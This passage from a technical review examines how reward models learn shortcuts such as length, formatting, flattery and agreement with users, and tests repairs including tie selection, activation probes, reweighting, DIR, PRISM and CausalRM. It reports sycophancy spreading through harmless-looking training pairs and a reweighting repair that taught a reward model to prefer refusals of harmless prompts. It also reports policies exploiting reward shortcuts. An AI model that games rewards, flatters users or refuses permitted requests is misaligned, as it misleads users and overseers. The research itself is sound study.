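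In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Image Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) used a network's internal features to measure how close an augmentation method's nearest examples came to each test corruption. They found that the trained network tended to do better on a corruption when those examples were closer to it. When they tested popular augmentation methods on new corruptions, chosen to be unlike those in the standard benchmark, robustness dropped significantly. These results suggest that variety helps mainly by making it more likely that some training example resembles the test.

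The analogy with reward models is closest for reWordBench, whose typos and odd symbols resemble image noise. It is weaker for shortcuts such as journal citations. Image noise usually only makes the input harder to read, but a shortcut predicts the right label in the training data, so continuing to use it helps the model fit that data.

### The same number of ties with less contrast

The hotel experiments described earlier isolate the effect of contrast better than the CROME comparison does. In the ties that raised accuracy under reversed correlations from 64% to 87%, the two hotels had opposite extremes of every shortcut. Moya and colleagues call these ties "informative" and compare them with "non-informative" ties, in which each hotel's shortcut values depend on its own value, as in the ordinary training data.

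In a non-informative tie, two hotels of nearly equal value therefore have nearly equal lobbies, building ages and staff numbers. Both kinds of tie include these fields, but the fields hardly differ within a non-informative pair, which would explain why the same number of non-informative ties helped less.

This matters for developers who collect ties from existing data. Two answers that labellers call equally good may well also have similar length and formatting, because style correlates with quality in the data. Such ties would be accurate but would do little to reduce a reward model's reliance on style.

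### Choosing ties by the gap between their scores

*Selective Tie Learning* is about how to choose ties when a developer can train on only some of a large pool. Moya and colleagues start with a model trained only on ordinary preference pairs. For each tie, they calculate the margin m, the difference between the model's scores for the two tied answers. In the linear model, m = βθ_s·d, where θ_s contains the shortcut weights and d is the difference in shortcut features.

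Averaged over the two possible labels, the gradient of the loss on the tie is

(β/2) tanh(m/2) d.

The function tanh is zero at zero and levels off at 1. At a margin of 1, tanh(m/2) is 0.46, the difference between the pushes of 0.73 and 0.27 in the earlier example. It rises to 0.76 at a margin of 2 and 0.96 at a margin of 4. At a margin of zero, the gradient is also zero, so the tie doesn't change the model, however different the two answers look.

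The gradient gives only the immediate push. The ordinary pairs pull the shortcut weights back, and the quality weights adjust at the same time. To include these effects, Moya and colleagues define E as the average squared contribution of the shortcuts to the score gaps in ordinary pairs. A small amount of training on tie j then reduces E in proportion to its influence:

A_j = (β/2N) · tanh(m_j/2) · ⟨∇E, K⁻¹d_j⟩.

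Here N is the number of ordinary pairs, ∇E is the direction in which reliance on shortcuts grows fastest, and K describes how strongly the ordinary pairs resist a change in the shortcut weights once the quality weights have adjusted. The angle brackets denote a sum of products, which is large when the tie's push, after these adjustments, opposes the model's current reliance on shortcuts.

When the total weight on ties is small, the best ties to use are those with the highest influence. Calculating influence exactly requires K and knowledge of the shortcut features, which developers of real reward models rarely have. They can calculate the margin from just the model's outputs on the two answers.

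Moya and colleagues show when the margin is a good substitute for influence. If feature differences in the pool follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of correlations as the ordinary data, the expected influence of a tie with margin m is proportional to m · tanh(m/2). A tie with a margin of 2 then has about 3.3 times the expected influence of a tie with a margin of 1. Under this assumption, the best rule that uses only margins is to pick the ties with the largest absolute margins.

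In linear models, the influence formula was off by about 4% on average and almost always predicted correctly whether a tie would raise or lower E. Choosing 100 ties by margin gave the same accuracy when the correlations were reversed as choosing about 300 at random.

### Results with 500 ties

The language-model tests used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 5,000 ordinary preference pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. In one task, a new version of the hotel comparison, each tie paired a hotel's profile with a copy that had another hotel's values in seven irrelevant fields, such as floor number and lobby size.

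The other task used real answers from a safety dataset, and the correct choice was always the safe answer. The researchers inserted up to eight blue diamond emojis into each answer. The safe answer usually had more diamonds than the other answer in training and fewer in the reversed test. Each tie paired a safe answer with the same answer without the diamonds.

The table shows accuracy with 500 ties. In the "removed" columns, the shortcut is unrelated to quality.

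| Selection | Hotels, reversed | Hotels, removed | Emojis, reversed | Emojis, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.6% | 85.7% | 59.3% | 77.5% |
| Largest margins | 92.1% | 92.9% | 68.4% | 81.3% |

The columns for removed correlations show whether the model has just learned the opposite shortcut. A model that had learned to prefer fewer diamonds would do well when the correlation was reversed but gain nothing when it was removed. Selection by margin improved results in both cases.

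Training on all 2,000 ties raised accuracy under reversal to 95.3% on hotels and about 75.5% on emojis, so selecting ties mainly saves training time. In a single run with Qwen3-4B, a larger model, 500 selected ties gave 62.6% accuracy on reversed hotels, compared with 27.2% for random ties. The gap was smaller on emojis, at 71.1% compared with 63.4%.

These gains provide little evidence about whether a wider range of neutral pairs helps. Every emoji tie varies only the number of diamonds, and selection by margin probably favours answers that had many diamonds to remove. In both tasks, Moya and colleagues knew the shortcut and used it to build the pool. They say that how to build a useful pool for an unknown shortcut is still an open question.

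They also found that it matters when ties enter training. The results above come from new models trained on ordinary pairs and ties together. Adding all 2,000 ties to a model already trained on the ordinary hotel pairs gave only 80.2% accuracy under reversal. The average squared score gap between tied answers, which should be near zero, rose from 27.4 to 32.8 in this model but fell to 0.5 in the new one. So accuracy can improve substantially while the model remains just as sensitive to the shortcut.

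### What selection by margin can miss

Margins reflect only the shortcuts the model currently uses. Suppose length has a weight of 0.5 and journal citations have a weight of zero. With β at 1, a tie whose answers differ by two units of length has a margin of 1, while a tie whose answers differ by two citations has a margin of zero. Selecting ties by margin therefore keeps the length tie and drops the citation tie.

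That is sensible if the model never learns to use citations. But in the earlier three-feature example, ties that varied only shortcut A shifted weight onto shortcut B. If citations are correlated with length, removing the citation ties could let the model replace length with citations. This risk is an inference from the formulas, and *Selective Tie Learning* doesn't test it.

A margin can also be zero because two shortcuts cancel. If length and bullet points each have a weight of 0.5, an answer that is two units longer scores the same as one with two more bullet points. Training on this neutral pair changes neither weight, even though the model relies on both features. A neutral pair in which one answer is longer and also has more bullet points would have a large margin, and training on it would reduce both weights.

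The selected ties may be redundant too. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that training on one tie also shrinks the margins of similar ties, an effect that a single ranking doesn't account for. Most of the top 500 ties could therefore vary the same shortcut, the one the model uses most. The filters in RRM and CROME may have a milder version of this problem.

Pairs that vary many features at once reduce the risk. For example, a tie with a large difference in length has a large margin and may also happen to vary citations. A developer could also reserve part of the budget for randomly chosen ties, or recalculate the margins after each round of training. Both would sacrifice some of the efficiency that selection provides, and it isn't known how much protection they would add.

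### Harmless-looking pairs can carry a bias

Recent work on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, suggests that reading neutral pairs may not be enough to make sure they are neutral.

Biased labelling is one known cause of sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) identifies a form of labeller bias that predicts when a learned reward will favour agreement over correctness. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that sycophancy can also arise without examples of it in the data. Each of their "neutral" pairs has a preferred answer and a rejected one, and "neutral" means only that the answers look harmless.

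The experiment used OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter language model with public training data. The sycophancy test used 1,000 factual questions that the model had answered correctly. A simulated user then objected in one of 11 ways, and the model switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases before DPO and 32% afterwards.

In half of the main DPO data, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one on the same test. Yet only 4% of all training examples had more than one turn. Just 11 included a factual correction by the user, and none showed the model giving in to a wrong objection.

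When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels on the pairs written by these two models, the trained model's sycophancy rate fell from 35% to 0.6%. Across 15 combinations of models, the ratio between the sycophancy rates of the models that wrote the chosen and rejected answers explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect, which suggests the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset.

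More varied sources reduced the problem. In the other large part of the DPO data, the answers came from 23 models and GPT-4.1 chose the winners. Training on that part alone caused less than half of the increase. But Blank and colleagues attribute this to a less extreme average, since a very sycophantic model is less likely to have written all the winning answers in a mixed pool. Better models still tend to win and to be more sycophantic, so some of the bias remains.

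For ties, the direction of the labels should matter most. Moya and colleagues warn that always labelling ties in the same direction introduces a bias, so they choose the winner at random. If one model wrote the first answer in every tie and the first answer always won, the reward model could learn to favour that model's habits from pairs that look harmless. Random labels or a symmetric tie loss should cancel this effect, which is plausible because reversing the labels produced opposite results.

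The same finding suggests a way to widen the range of neutral pairs. Answers from two models can differ in traits that no reader would notice, and labelling them as equally good would push the reward model to ignore those traits without anyone naming them. The larger model's answers are usually better, so a pair would count as a tie only if the two answers had matched content or were paired with a question unrelated to both. Blank and colleagues tested only pairs with a winner, so it is still only a prediction that such ties would reduce sycophancy.

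## What happens to the other shortcuts when one is removed

Most published repairs for reward models target a shortcut developers have already identified, usually length. In the earlier three-feature example, ties that covered only shortcut A moved some weight onto shortcut B, so a targeted repair could make a reward model rely more on another shortcut. The repair could also reduce the model's reliance on related shortcuts, or have no effect on them.

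Few studies have checked how removing one shortcut affects the others. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on repairing preference learning, and none reported enough about untargeted shortcuts to rule out that the repair had strengthened one. Twelve showed that answer quality improved after optimisation, but a net improvement can hide a new shortcut that does less damage than the old one.

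### Precedents in image and text classifiers

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that, in image classifiers with several shortcuts, reducing one shortcut increased dependence on others. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in language models, treats the interaction between shortcuts as an open problem, one that is harder when the shortcuts are unknown.

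Lamparth and colleagues expect the same thing in reward models, because shortcuts are partly informative about quality and correlated with one another. This could happen at two stages. A reward model can shift weight between shortcuts during retraining, and a policy can switch shortcuts during optimisation, even if the reward model's other weights never change.

Joshi and He (2022) found a related problem in text classifiers trained on counterfactual edits, in which someone changes just enough words to reverse the correct label. For example, an editor might change "a gripping story with a superb cast" to "a tedious story with a superb cast". The words "superb cast" now appear under both labels, so this pair doesn't train the classifier to use them, even though they help predict the label in ordinary reviews. Training on only a few kinds of edit can therefore make a model less likely to use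 other useful features that weren't edited. CROME's rewritten pairs could in principle make a reward model less likely to use quality features that the oracle's criteria leave out.

### A shorter but more confident policy

The most direct evidence on reward models comes from the length-penalty experiment by Lamparth and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted λ/100 from the reward for every token in an answer. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8, with four runs at each setting.

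| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage.

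Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence. But hedging makes an answer longer, and with λ at 8, a ten-token hedge incurs a penalty of 0.8 points. The length penalty would therefore discourage hedging even if the reward model scored confident and hedged answers the same. It would also discourage working that helps the policy reach the right answer. A run with the length penalty and no reward model would help to separate these explanations. Either way, a developer who tracked only length would have considered the repair successful.

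The same group also examined 14,375 replies by eight language models to Reddit posters whose behaviour other users had judged to be wrong. Replies that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter on average, so a length penalty could favour sycophancy. But sycophancy did not change reliably in the GRPO runs, which suggests that a correlation between two shortcuts is not enough to predict that one will replace the other.

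### Removing a bias from the activations

Developers can try to remove a feature from the reward model's internal state instead of penalising it from outside. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tried this in *One Bias After Another* on five reward models, four of them among the strongest available at the time and one older. Length was still a problem in all five. The older model favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones penalised them so heavily that they sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove verbosity bias from the training data had gone too far.

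Their repair needs no retraining. For length, they took correct answers to school mathematics questions (171 words on average) and had a language model pad them out (to 477 words). They ran both versions through the reward model and recorded its internal state just before the final scoring layer. The average state for padded answers minus the average for short ones, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p, which they call a probe. When the reward model scores a new answer with internal state h, the method replaces h with

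h − α(p·h)p.

With α at 1, this removes everything in h that lies along p.

Removing one shortcut affects others differently depending on how the reward model represents them. In an invented example with a two-dimensional state and a linear scoring layer, the length direction is (1, 0) and flattery moves the state by (0.6, 0.8). If the scoring weights are (0.5, 0.5), removing the length direction reduces the points flattery adds from 0.7 to 0.4. If the weights are (−0.5, 0.5), as in a model that penalises length, the removal increases them from 0.1 to 0.4. In both cases, a shortcut at right angles to the length direction would affect the score as much as before.

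Fein and colleagues found that some biases yield to this method and others do not:

| Bias | Before the repair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Favoured wordy answers in the older model, penalised them in several newer ones | Much smaller bias, with no loss of accuracy on short answers |
| Expressed uncertainty | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with a hedge | Smaller penalty in all five models |
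| Position of an answer in a list | Accuracy varied by 2 to 28% with position | Less variation in three models |
| Agreement with the user | Preferred the user's wrong answer in 24 to 63% of cases | Harmful agreement fell only at the expense of helpful agreement or other qualities |
| Writing style of particular language models | Weak correlations with the score, about 0.1 on average and up to 0.4 | Too dependent on the prompt for one direction to remove, in their view |

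The agreement figures cover only questions that the reward model got right when the user suggested no answer. Agreeing with a user who is right is useful, but the reward models seem to represent it along much the same direction as agreeing with a user who is wrong, so removing one removes the other.

Even when a bias can be removed, removing it can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues appended a low, medium or high confidence rating to each correct answer and checked whether the reward model's preference for higher ratings correlated with its ability to answer the question. For one Skywork model, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but removing one and a half times as much reduced it to 0.01. For another, full removal reduced the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. The right amount to remove differs between models, and developers have to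 find it by testing.

### New data and new shortcuts

Fein and colleagues also tested the length repair on data they had not used to build it. For each new question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a language model wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked one. The average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but the accuracy of the chosen answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. There was little to gain, because a correlation of 0.076 accounts for only about 0.6% of the variation in scores. On open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval, with a probe built from other AlpacaEval prompts, the correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-corrected win rate improved for four of the five reward models.

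On RewardBench 2, the mathematics probe also reduced the older model's correlation between score and length, from 0.61 to 0.07, but one newer model's correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.31. Fein and colleagues count this rise as the intended effect, because the newer model had penalised wordy answers in mathematics. But its correlation on RewardBench 2 was already positive, so correcting a bias on one kind of data may make the bias worse on another.

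These results are all about whether the repair of one bias carries over to new data. Transfer to a new shortcut would mean, for example, that removing the length direction also made the reward model less likely to agree with users. Removing the length, position and uncertainty directions together gave an average accuracy of 69.3% on RewardBench 2, the same as removing length alone and slightly below the original 70.1%. The repairs therefore seem compatible, but overall accuracy doesn't measure whether each one changed the other biases.

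### A length repair that taught refusal

Wang and colleagues change the training data instead. Their method, patterning, estimates how giving each preference pair more weight would change the reward model's loss on each part of RM-Bench. It then solves for weights that should move those losses in a chosen direction and retrains the reward model on the reweighted pairs. On pairs where the wrong answer has the richer style, this produced the 14.2-point gain reported earlier.

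The gain came with a large drop in accuracy on the RM-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. On these prompts, a reward model should score a helpful answer above a refusal. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% when the helpful answer also had the richer style, and from 92.2% to 75.4% when the two styles matched.

Each weight belongs to a particular training pair, so Wang and colleagues could look for the cause. In 2,112 of about 74,500 pairs, the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen answer was more than twice as long. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, compared with 0.97 overall. About 27% of them had received negative weights. The method swaps the labels when a weight is negative, so the reward model was trained to prefer the refusal in nearly 600 pairs.

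These pairs teach a reward model to prefer longer answers, but also to prefer helping over refusing. Weakening the first preference also weakened the second. When Wang and colleagues reset the weights of these pairs to 1 and trained again, the 44.1-point loss shrank to 13.3 points, and the gain on the hard style pairs stayed intact at 14.6 points. This is good evidence that these pairs caused most of the loss, but not all of it.

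A more detailed target, with separate losses for each subject area, nearly eliminated the problem. Accuracy on the harmless prompts with richly styled helpful answers fell by only 1.7 points. But the gain on the hard style pairs was smaller, at 10.2 points, and accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark outside the areas the target listed, fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the less detailed target.

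The weights carried over well to related models. Wang and colleagues calculated them once, on Gemma 2 9B, and reused them to train other reward models. The gain on the hard style pairs was 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. Reusing the weights avoids repeating the original calculation, which took about 2,000 GPU-hours. Like the tests on new data, though, this experiment applies the same repair in a new setting.

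The repair also seems to cover less than it was meant to. The weights from the simpler target varied mainly with length, not Markdown. Among pairs of similar length, they had almost no correlation with lists or headings.

### Length repairs tested on other features

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, provide a rare case in which researchers applied a length-only repair and reported results for several other features. They sorted RewardBench pairs by whether the preferred answer had more or less of a feature than the rejected one. A reward model that relies on the feature should do better on the first group. One of the repairs simply subtracts a point for every 1,000 characters. These are the results for FsfairX, a reward model with about 7 billion parameters:

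| Feature | Preferred answer has more of it | Preferred answer has less of it |
|---|---|---|
| Length (targeted) | 95.1 → 93.5% | 77.9 → 85.1% |
| Exclamation marks | 90.8 → 91.5% | 71.1 → 77.3% |
| Words shared with the prompt | 79.5 → 86.7% | 82.5 → 86.0% |

With the length penalty, the gap between the two groups, which measures the bias towards exclamation marks, shrank from about 20 points to 14. This is probably because answers with more exclamation marks also tend to be longer. The penalty only subtracts points for length, so it can't have changed how the reward model scores an exclamation mark. If a policy learned to add exclamation marks without adding length, the penalty would offer no protection.

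(The table leaves out paragraph breaks because the paper's percentages imply that the length repairs and the original model were scored on different numbers of pairs. It also leaves out bold text, where one group seems to contain only three pairs.)

Shinoda and colleagues used the repaired reward models to label data for DPO. The penalty raised the policies' length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval in all four combinations of reward model and policy, but lowered their ordinary win rates by 3 to 7 points.

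A second length repair, which estimates how scores vary with length across a dataset and subtracts the trend, can overcorrect. On RM-Bench, it changed FsfairX's accuracy from 88% to 60% when the correct answer had the richer style, and from 50% to 80% when the wrong answer did, so the reward model now favoured plain answers. Lamparth and colleagues tested the same method on AlpacaEval with five other reward models. Across all prompts, the average correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, so its selections depend on the correlation within each prompt. By that measure, the four newest models ended up favouring shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before.

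### Five biases at the level of neurons

Shinoda and colleagues' own method, CIRM, targets five features at once: length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. It finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each feature, which make up less than 2% of the total. When the reward model scores an answer, CIRM replaces the activity of those neurons with their median values over a sample of 500 RewardBench items, so their activity no longer differs between answers.

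Accuracy held steady or rose slightly when the preferred answer was shorter, shared fewer words with the prompt or had fewer exclamation marks. It fell when the preferred answer had fewer paragraph breaks, from 90.7% to 89.6% with a 2-billion-parameter reward model and from 75.6% to 74.9% with FsfairX. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the interventions for different biases may interact, but leave the question to future work. They add that intervening on the paragraph neurons still helped when they used the reward model to train a policy.

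The result for paragraph breaks is weak evidence of an interaction. The published percentages are consistent with a group of 279 pairs, so the two falls would be only three pairs and two pairs. The improvements on the other features would be no more than two pairs each. CIRM also targeted paragraph breaks, so even a large fall would not have shown what happens to a shortcut it doesn't target.

CIRM did better in the policy tests, raising length-corrected win rates by 0.4 to 4.4 points across all four combinations. Those results support using it, but they don't show which shortcuts it weakened.

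### Five repairs, each tested on its own target

To test whether a reward model relies on a feature, researchers need pairs of answers that differ in that feature and little else. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it, so that both versions carried similar traces of rewriting. People judged 100 pairs for each feature. On average, the reward models and language-model judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

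The repair is a form of augmentation with a winner in each pair. Bharadwaj and colleagues took preference pairs in which neither answer had the feature, added the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the original chosen answer as the winner. They then fine-tuned existing reward models on 500 to 1,000 examples for each feature. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

| Feature | How often the reward model prefers the version with more of it | Disagreement with the human majority |
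|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 |

Only the reductions in disagreement for jargon and vagueness are clearly larger than chance. For lists and flattery, the original reward models favored the feature no more than people did, so lowering that preference may have moved them away from human judgment. This is the overcorrection risk noted earlier for pairs in which the better answer always has less of the shortcut. Neutral pairs avoid this risk, but they are meant to bring the feature's weight to zero, which would also be wrong for a feature that people value.

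Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each. The preference for longer versions fell from 60.1% to 45.2% (33.7% among people), and the preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23% (20.9% among people). Both changes were close to those from the separate repairs. The preference for vague answers fell by about 22 points, compared with 30 in the separate repair, but the joint training used half as many vagueness pairs. So the three repairs did not obviously undo one another, and accuracy on RewardBench fell by only about 0.9 points.

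With five repaired versions of each reward model and five sets of test pairs, there are 25 possible results per model. Bharadwaj and colleagues report only the five in which the repair and the test match, so we don't know how the jargon repair affected flattery, or how the joint repair affected flattery and lists. The other 20 results would show directly whether removing one shortcut weakens or strengthens the rest, and getting them would require no new training or human labels.

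## Learning invariance in the representation instead of from examples

Another group of methods works on the reward model's internal representation, the list of numbers h from which a small final layer computes the score. If h contained no information about length, the score couldn't depend on length, no matter how unusual a policy's later answers were. Researchers hope this will block a shortcut in every form it might take, without the need to collect example edits that show the model each form. Unlike the probes described earlier, which remove a direction from h after training, these methods change how the model learns h.

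### Independence from a measured shortcut

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) introduced distribution matching for reward models. The method takes preference pairs and a measurement of one named shortcut, such as length. During training, it groups the answers by that measurement and adds a penalty, the maximum mean discrepancy, that grows as the groups' distributions move apart.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* points out that turning an answer of length 100 into an otherwise identical answer of length 50 is very hard, so distribution matching only requires statistical independence from length. Under the paper's causal assumptions, every invariant reward model meets this condition, but so do some models that aren't invariant. Suppose half the prompts ask for code and half for advice. A reward model adds a point to long coding answers and subtracts one from short ones, and does the reverse for advice.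 Over all prompts, long and short answers have the same distribution of scores, yet changing the length of any answer changes its score.

Requiring the reward to be independent of length can also remove some information about quality. If longer answers are better on average, a perfect reward correlates with length even though it depends only on quality.

### Information-theoretic debiasing

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, measure dependence by mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. Unlike a correlation coefficient, it is zero only when the two quantities are independent, so it also captures relationships that aren't straight lines. Their method, DIR, needs ordinary preference pairs and a label b for each pair, such as whether the chosen answer is the longer one.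 The aim is to maximise

I(prediction; prompt and answers) − λ I(prediction; b),

where the prediction is the reward model's verdict on which answer wins, and λ sets how heavily the objective penalises the bias.

These quantities are too hard to compute exactly, so DIR uses a bound for each. The bound on the first term leads to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. For the second, a small classifier q tries to predict b from Δh, the chosen answer's representation minus the rejected answer's. In a batch of B pairs, the bound is the average over pairs i of

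log q(bᵢ | Δhᵢ) − (1/B) Σⱼ log q(bⱼ | Δhᵢ),

which measures how much better the classifier predicts a pair's own label than labels from the whole batch. Suppose half the pairs have each label. A classifier that gives the right label 90% scores 1.10, and one that can only say 50% scores zero. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model so that the classifier's advantage disappears. (The printed loss has the opposite sign, which would strengthen the bias, but the text makes the aim clear.)

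DIR did best on formatting. Li and colleagues added pairs that favoured bold text or lists for no good reason. These pairs made up about 2% of the training data. An ordinary reward model then preferred the bold version of an answer 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. With DIR, the figures were 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50%.

DIR did less well on length. In the Skywork training data, the chosen answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones, yet an ordinary reward model's scores still correlated with length at 0.533 on RM-Bench. DIR lowered this correlation only to 0.468. A policy trained with the DIR model still averaged 66.2% on nine benchmarks, compared with 63.3% for one trained with a Skywork reward model and 62.8% for the starting policy.

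Li and colleagues also removed two biases at once, using a separate classifier for each. They added the opening "Yes, you are right." to answers in 40% or 80% of the training data, and 70% of the time they added it to the chosen answer. In the test, they added the same opening to wrong answers.

| Measure | Data with the opening | Ordinary model | DIR, length only | DIR, sycophancy only | DIR, both |
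|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between score and length | 40% | 0.48 | 0.42 | Not reported | 0.44 |
| Correlation between score and length | 80% | 0.47 | 0.41 | Not reported | 0.42 |
| Accuracy when the wrong answer has the opening | 40% | 82.6% | Not reported | 88.6% | 84.4% |
| Accuracy when the wrong answer has the opening | 80% | 79.7% | Not reported | 86.2% | 85.1% |

The joint repair improved on the ordinary model every time, but never matched the repair that targeted a single bias. When the opening appeared in 40% of the data, the joint repair achieved less than a third of the single-bias repair's gain against sycophancy.

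The entries marked "not reported" would test a shortcut the model was not trained to ignore. Li and colleagues had trained one model to ignore only length and another to ignore only the opening, so they could have tested each on the other bias without new training. The repairs may also have a wider benefit. On the RM-Bench pairs where the wrong answer has the richer style, adding the sycophancy repair to the length repair raised accuracy from 44.3% to 46.9% in the 40% setting, but only from 44.8% to 45.2% in the 80% setting. DIR's tests included no bias that was both absent from training and known to be a problem.

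### PRISM and its kernels

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, target several shortcuts with one objective. Their method, PRISM, treats changes such as lengthening an answer or altering its tone as a mathematical group, which is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. It starts from a kernel κ, a function that measures how similar two answers are, and averages it over every transformed version of both:

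K(A1, A2) = ∫∫ κ(gA1, g′A2) dμ(g) dμ(g′),

where g and g′ range over the group and μ weights its operations evenly. Suppose the group has just two operations, "leave alone" and "switch padding on or off". K is then the average of four similarities, one for each combination of padded and unpadded versions. Replacing A1 with its padded version only changes the order of the four, so K stays the same. This is what makes the kernel group-invariant.

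The average is impractical to compute for a large group, so the theory approximates it with random feature maps. A feature map applies a sample of operations to each of a set of random template vectors. For each template, it then records the share of transformed versions whose dot product with the answer is below each of several thresholds. These shares form the vector Φ(A), and the dot product Φ(A1)·Φ(A2) approximates K. With enough templates, operations and thresholds, it also approximates one minus the average distance between all transformed versions of the two answers.

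The version that Ye and colleagues trained is much simpler. Each shortcut j has a measured value Φⱼ, such as a character count, the ratio of distinct words to total words, or a rating by GPT-4o. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(Δr − λ₁K) + λ₂ Σⱼ corr(r, Φⱼ)²,

where Δr is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and the correlations are over a batch. K is now a weighted average of exp(−(difference in Φⱼ)²/ωⱼ²), where ωⱼ sets how quickly similarity falls off. It is 1 when the two answers have identical shortcut values and close to zero when the values are far apart.

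K doesn't depend on the reward model's scores. It slightly raises the required margin when the two answers have similar shortcut values, which gives those pairs more influence. But λ₁ never exceeds 0.1 in training, so at a margin of 1, the largest possible adjustment raises the strength of the update only from 0.27 to 0.29. The correlation penalty therefore probably accounts for most of the method's effect, and it captures only linear relationships across a batch.

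The method also depends on a sensible list of shortcuts. Ye and colleagues include GPT-4o's ratings of creativity and helpfulness among the features they extract, although an answer's helpfulness is surely part of its quality. If those ratings are accurate, penalising their correlation with the reward model's score discourages the model from scoring good answers highly.

PRISM's generalisation bound limits how much worse the learned reward model can be than the best one in its class. Leaving out constants and confidence terms, the excess loss is at most about

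1/√N + λ₁(1/√m + 1/√|G| + 1/n) + λ₂√(m/N),

where N is the number of training pairs, |G| the number of sampled operations and n the number of thresholds. The paper uses m both for the number of templates and for the number of shortcuts. The proof assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, so the bound gives no guarantee under distribution shift.

On RewardBench, PRISM averaged 87.8%, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model with the same base model and training data. On RM-Bench, it averaged 71.0%, slightly above the 70.1% of a Skywork model. But on the pairs where the wrong answer has the richer style, PRISM got 46.9% right, which is below chance and behind five of the twelve models it was compared with. The best of those models got 53.0%.

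That result is surprising, because PRISM's scores on the same benchmark had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. One possible explanation is that scores can be uncorrelated with length across all prompts and still favour the longer answer to each prompt, as with the length repairs that Lamparth and colleagues tested. Another is that RM-Bench varies Markdown formatting, which is not on PRISM's list of features. If Markdown is responsible, PRISM's protection did not extend to an unlisted shortcut. Ye and colleagues don't report results on this split for an ordinary model trained on the same data, so it is unclear whether PRISM made the problem better or worse.

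All three shortcuts in the correlation test were among the features that PRISM measured in training. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the method benefits from knowing the shortcuts in advance, and they leave detecting them automatically to future work.

### Splitting the representation in two

The method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, called CausalRM, needs only preference pairs. It converts h into two shorter lists of numbers: z_c, with 128 entries, which should carry the causes of human preference, and z_nc, with 512 entries, which should carry everything else. The final layer can use only z_c. Training minimises

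L_pref + 0.001 KL_c + 0.001 KL_nc + 0.001 L_rec − 0.05 L_adv.

L_pref is the ordinary preference loss. The two KL terms limit how much information each part can hold, and L_rec penalises losing information needed to reconstruct h from both parts together. L_adv is the loss of an adversary, a second scoring layer trained to predict the preferred answer from z_nc alone. Gradient reversal trains the rest of the model to raise L_adv, which pushes information that predicts preferences out of z_nc.

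If length predicts the labels in the training data, the adversary can use it, so the objective pushes length out of z_nc. The model must then either encode length in z_c, where it can affect the score, or discard it. Only the limit on z_c favours discarding it, and that limit could equally favour keeping length and discarding a quality feature that takes more information to represent.

This risk seems real for InfoRM, an earlier method that compresses the whole representation without splitting it. The table compares the two methods with an ordinary reward model. All figures except those in the last row are pairwise accuracy.

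| Test | Ordinary | InfoRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, five new datasets | 83.0% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Dialogue, four new datasets | 59.7% | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| Planted opening, original dialogue data | 59.2% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Planted opening, new dialogue datasets | 53.9% | 57.3% | 61.2% |
| Score falls when a correct final answer becomes wrong | 65.0% | 29.1% | 86.1% |

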